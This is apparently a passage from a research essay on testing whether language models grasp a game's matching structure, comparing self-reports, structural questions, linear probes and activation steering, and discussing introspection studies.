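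### How asking can create the answer

A model can copy the other player's last letter without distinguishing one partner from many. The question "Is this a single player or a whole population?" puts that distinction into the text, and everything the model writes afterwards can depend on it. The model may then work out the correct answer even if the distinction played no part in its earlier moves.

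Lindsey's results show that describing the possibilities to a model can greatly affect what it reports. When he did not explain injections and only asked Claude Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept. When he included the explanation, the success rate was about 20%.

Asking a model questions can also change how well it plays. Requiring GPT-5.4 to name its opponent's strategy, predict the next move and state the best reply raised its score in one hide-and-seek role. But when Xie and colleagues used a similar format with Qwen2.5-32B, it lost 26.8 points per match as the seeker and 31.9 as the hider against a program that repeats winning moves. The comparison is imperfect because other details of the runs differed and one instruction was ambiguous. Even so, losses that large in 50-round matches make it unsafe to assume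 that questions don't affect play.

A tester can check for such an effect by comparing play under three conditions. The comparison uses the measure of change in play from the naming game, where 1 means full adaptation to the matching and 0 means none. The figures in this table are invented to show the patterns.

| Before choosing, the model answers | Already used the matching rule | Used it only after the question | Any question helps |
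|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| How many points a match earns | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Whether the partner changes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The question about points controls for the extra text and the extra chance to think about the game. Without it, the tester could mistake a general benefit of answering questions for an effect of the structural question.

Asking the question in a separate copy of the transcript keeps it from affecting the game, but the question may still produce the answer. In a standard language model, the activations for each token depend only on the text up to that point, so both copies have the same activations for the history they share, apart from tiny numerical differences. Any view of the partner that the model forms while reading that history is therefore available in both copies. The answer shows that the model could reach this view, and its moves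 in the game, where the question wasn't asked, show whether it used the view.

Psychologists face the same problem with people, who can give plausible but invented accounts of their own thinking. In some experiments, people didn't notice that the experimenter had swapped the option they chose for another. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites "no-report" methods as a precedent. Researchers use these methods to study a mental process separately from any reports they ask for. The condition without a question serves the same purpose here.

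### Reading the number of partners from the network

With access to the activations, a tester can look for a view of the partner without asking. The usual tool is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on activations while the language model itself stays unchanged. If h is the list of activations just before the model picks a letter, the probe calculates

P(many partners) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

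where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts them until the probe separates prompts with a fixed partner from prompts with a population.

A probe may succeed only by detecting a superficial difference between prompts, such as the number 24 if it appears only in the population prompts. It is better to train the probe on prompts that state the matching and test it on prompts where the matching must be inferred from the history. The tester should also train a probe on the word representations that enter the first layer. When Singh and colleagues did this for tasks that supposedly required models to know their own activations, these simple probes matched or beat the models' answers.

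A probe that passes this check may still only be counting letter changes. To test for this, the tester can keep the history constant and vary the stated reliability of fixed partners. A switch is weaker evidence when fixed partners often change letters, so the output of a probe that reads the model's actual estimate should change with the stated reliability.

Information that a probe can find may play no part in the model's behavior. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a signal into one of nine sentences and tested published versions of OLMo 3 32B from different stages of training. Early in training, a probe located the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, which is chance. By the end of base training, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. Before any training,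 when the network's weights were random, the probe still reached 37.2%, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the labels. An untrained network can hardly understand anything, so a probe's success does not prove that a model understands the information the probe finds.

To test whether the signal matters, the tester has to alter it and see whether play changes. The calculation that Rubin and colleagues use for their injections would serve:

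new h = h + α × r × v.

Here v is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, r is the typical size of the activations, and α sets the strength of the push. Given the history of four Js and an F, and a prompt that describes a fixed partner, a model that uses its representation of the matching should pick F. Pushing the activations towards "many partners" should make it pick J.

The direction might just favor the letter J, so the tester has to swap the letters in half of the histories. An equally large push in a random direction should have little effect. The real direction should also have little effect when the history has five matches on one letter, because that letter is then the best choice under either arrangement. In a separate copy, the same push should make the model more likely to answer that its partners change. If only the answers change, the signal affects only what the model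 reports. The push could instead change the moves and leave the answers the same, which would mean the model uses a view that it doesn't report, much like the injected state in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*.

Sobotka and colleagues and *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* both used this approach to estimate what a model believes about a single opponent. Neither measures whether a network represents one partner or many. Labels for such a probe would be easy to produce because the experimenter's program records every pairing.

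### What self-reports are good for

Probes require access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Singh and colleagues had to use other models because only Anthropic could run Lindsey's experiment on the same Claude model. A structural question works on any model that accepts text, and asking it takes one short call.

A model's report is also a good check on the prompt. If the model describes a fixed partner when the experimenter meant a population, the experimenter can look for the sentence that gave this impression. This doesn't require the model to introspect, because any careful reader's opinion would be useful. In the naming game, the 40 answers about a single player exposed such a mismatch.

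Self-reports can also suggest hypotheses. GPT-4.1's advice to "lock in" to the first successful name gave both sides of the data-leakage dispute a specific strategy to compare with the groups' behavior. The advice would have been just as useful for this if the model had made it up on the spot.

A tester needs more evidence to use a self-report as a measurement than to use it as a source of ideas. A sensible order is to ask the model first, then run paired prompts based on its answers, and then examine its activations if the weights are available and its answers don't match its moves.

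### What "understanding" should mean

The simplest standard is that a model understands a game if it correctly answers questions about the game. Barrie and Törnberg apply this standard when they write of GPT-4.1 that "it does understand the basic structure of the scenario". The standard is easy to apply and is enough for checking only whether a prompt is readable. But a model can meet it by recalling a textbook or making an assumption that happens to be right.

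A more demanding standard is that a model's answers, inferences and moves should be consistent with one another. A model that understands how it is matched with partners should give different answers when the stated rule changes. When the prompt doesn't state the rule, the model's estimates should follow the evidence in the history. When the best move depends on the matching, the model should change its moves without being asked about the matching, and those moves should agree with its answers. It should also do all this in new wordings and unfamiliar games, because a stored table of responses could pass any test that uses only familiar ones.

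Many people would fail this standard. For example, the participants in the 2015 naming game agreed on a name without knowing how large their group was. It seems right to say that they understood how to coordinate but not the size of the group. The standard applies to one fact at a time, so a player who fails it on one fact may still understand others.

A more serious objection is that a model may understand the matching but ignore it for some other reason, as GPT-5.6 Luna apparently did with the risk of loss until the prompt stated a goal. A failure to adapt is therefore evidence against understanding only if the model accepts the goal the prompt gives it.

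Singh and colleagues set a stricter condition for introspection by requiring that the model represent its own states *as* its own. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number passes a threshold could give accurate reports without meeting this condition. The condition is reasonable for claims about self-knowledge, but too strict for claims about whether a model understands a game. A chess player can understand a position without knowing how their mind evaluates it, and a model could likewise understand that its partners change without being able to say how it knows.
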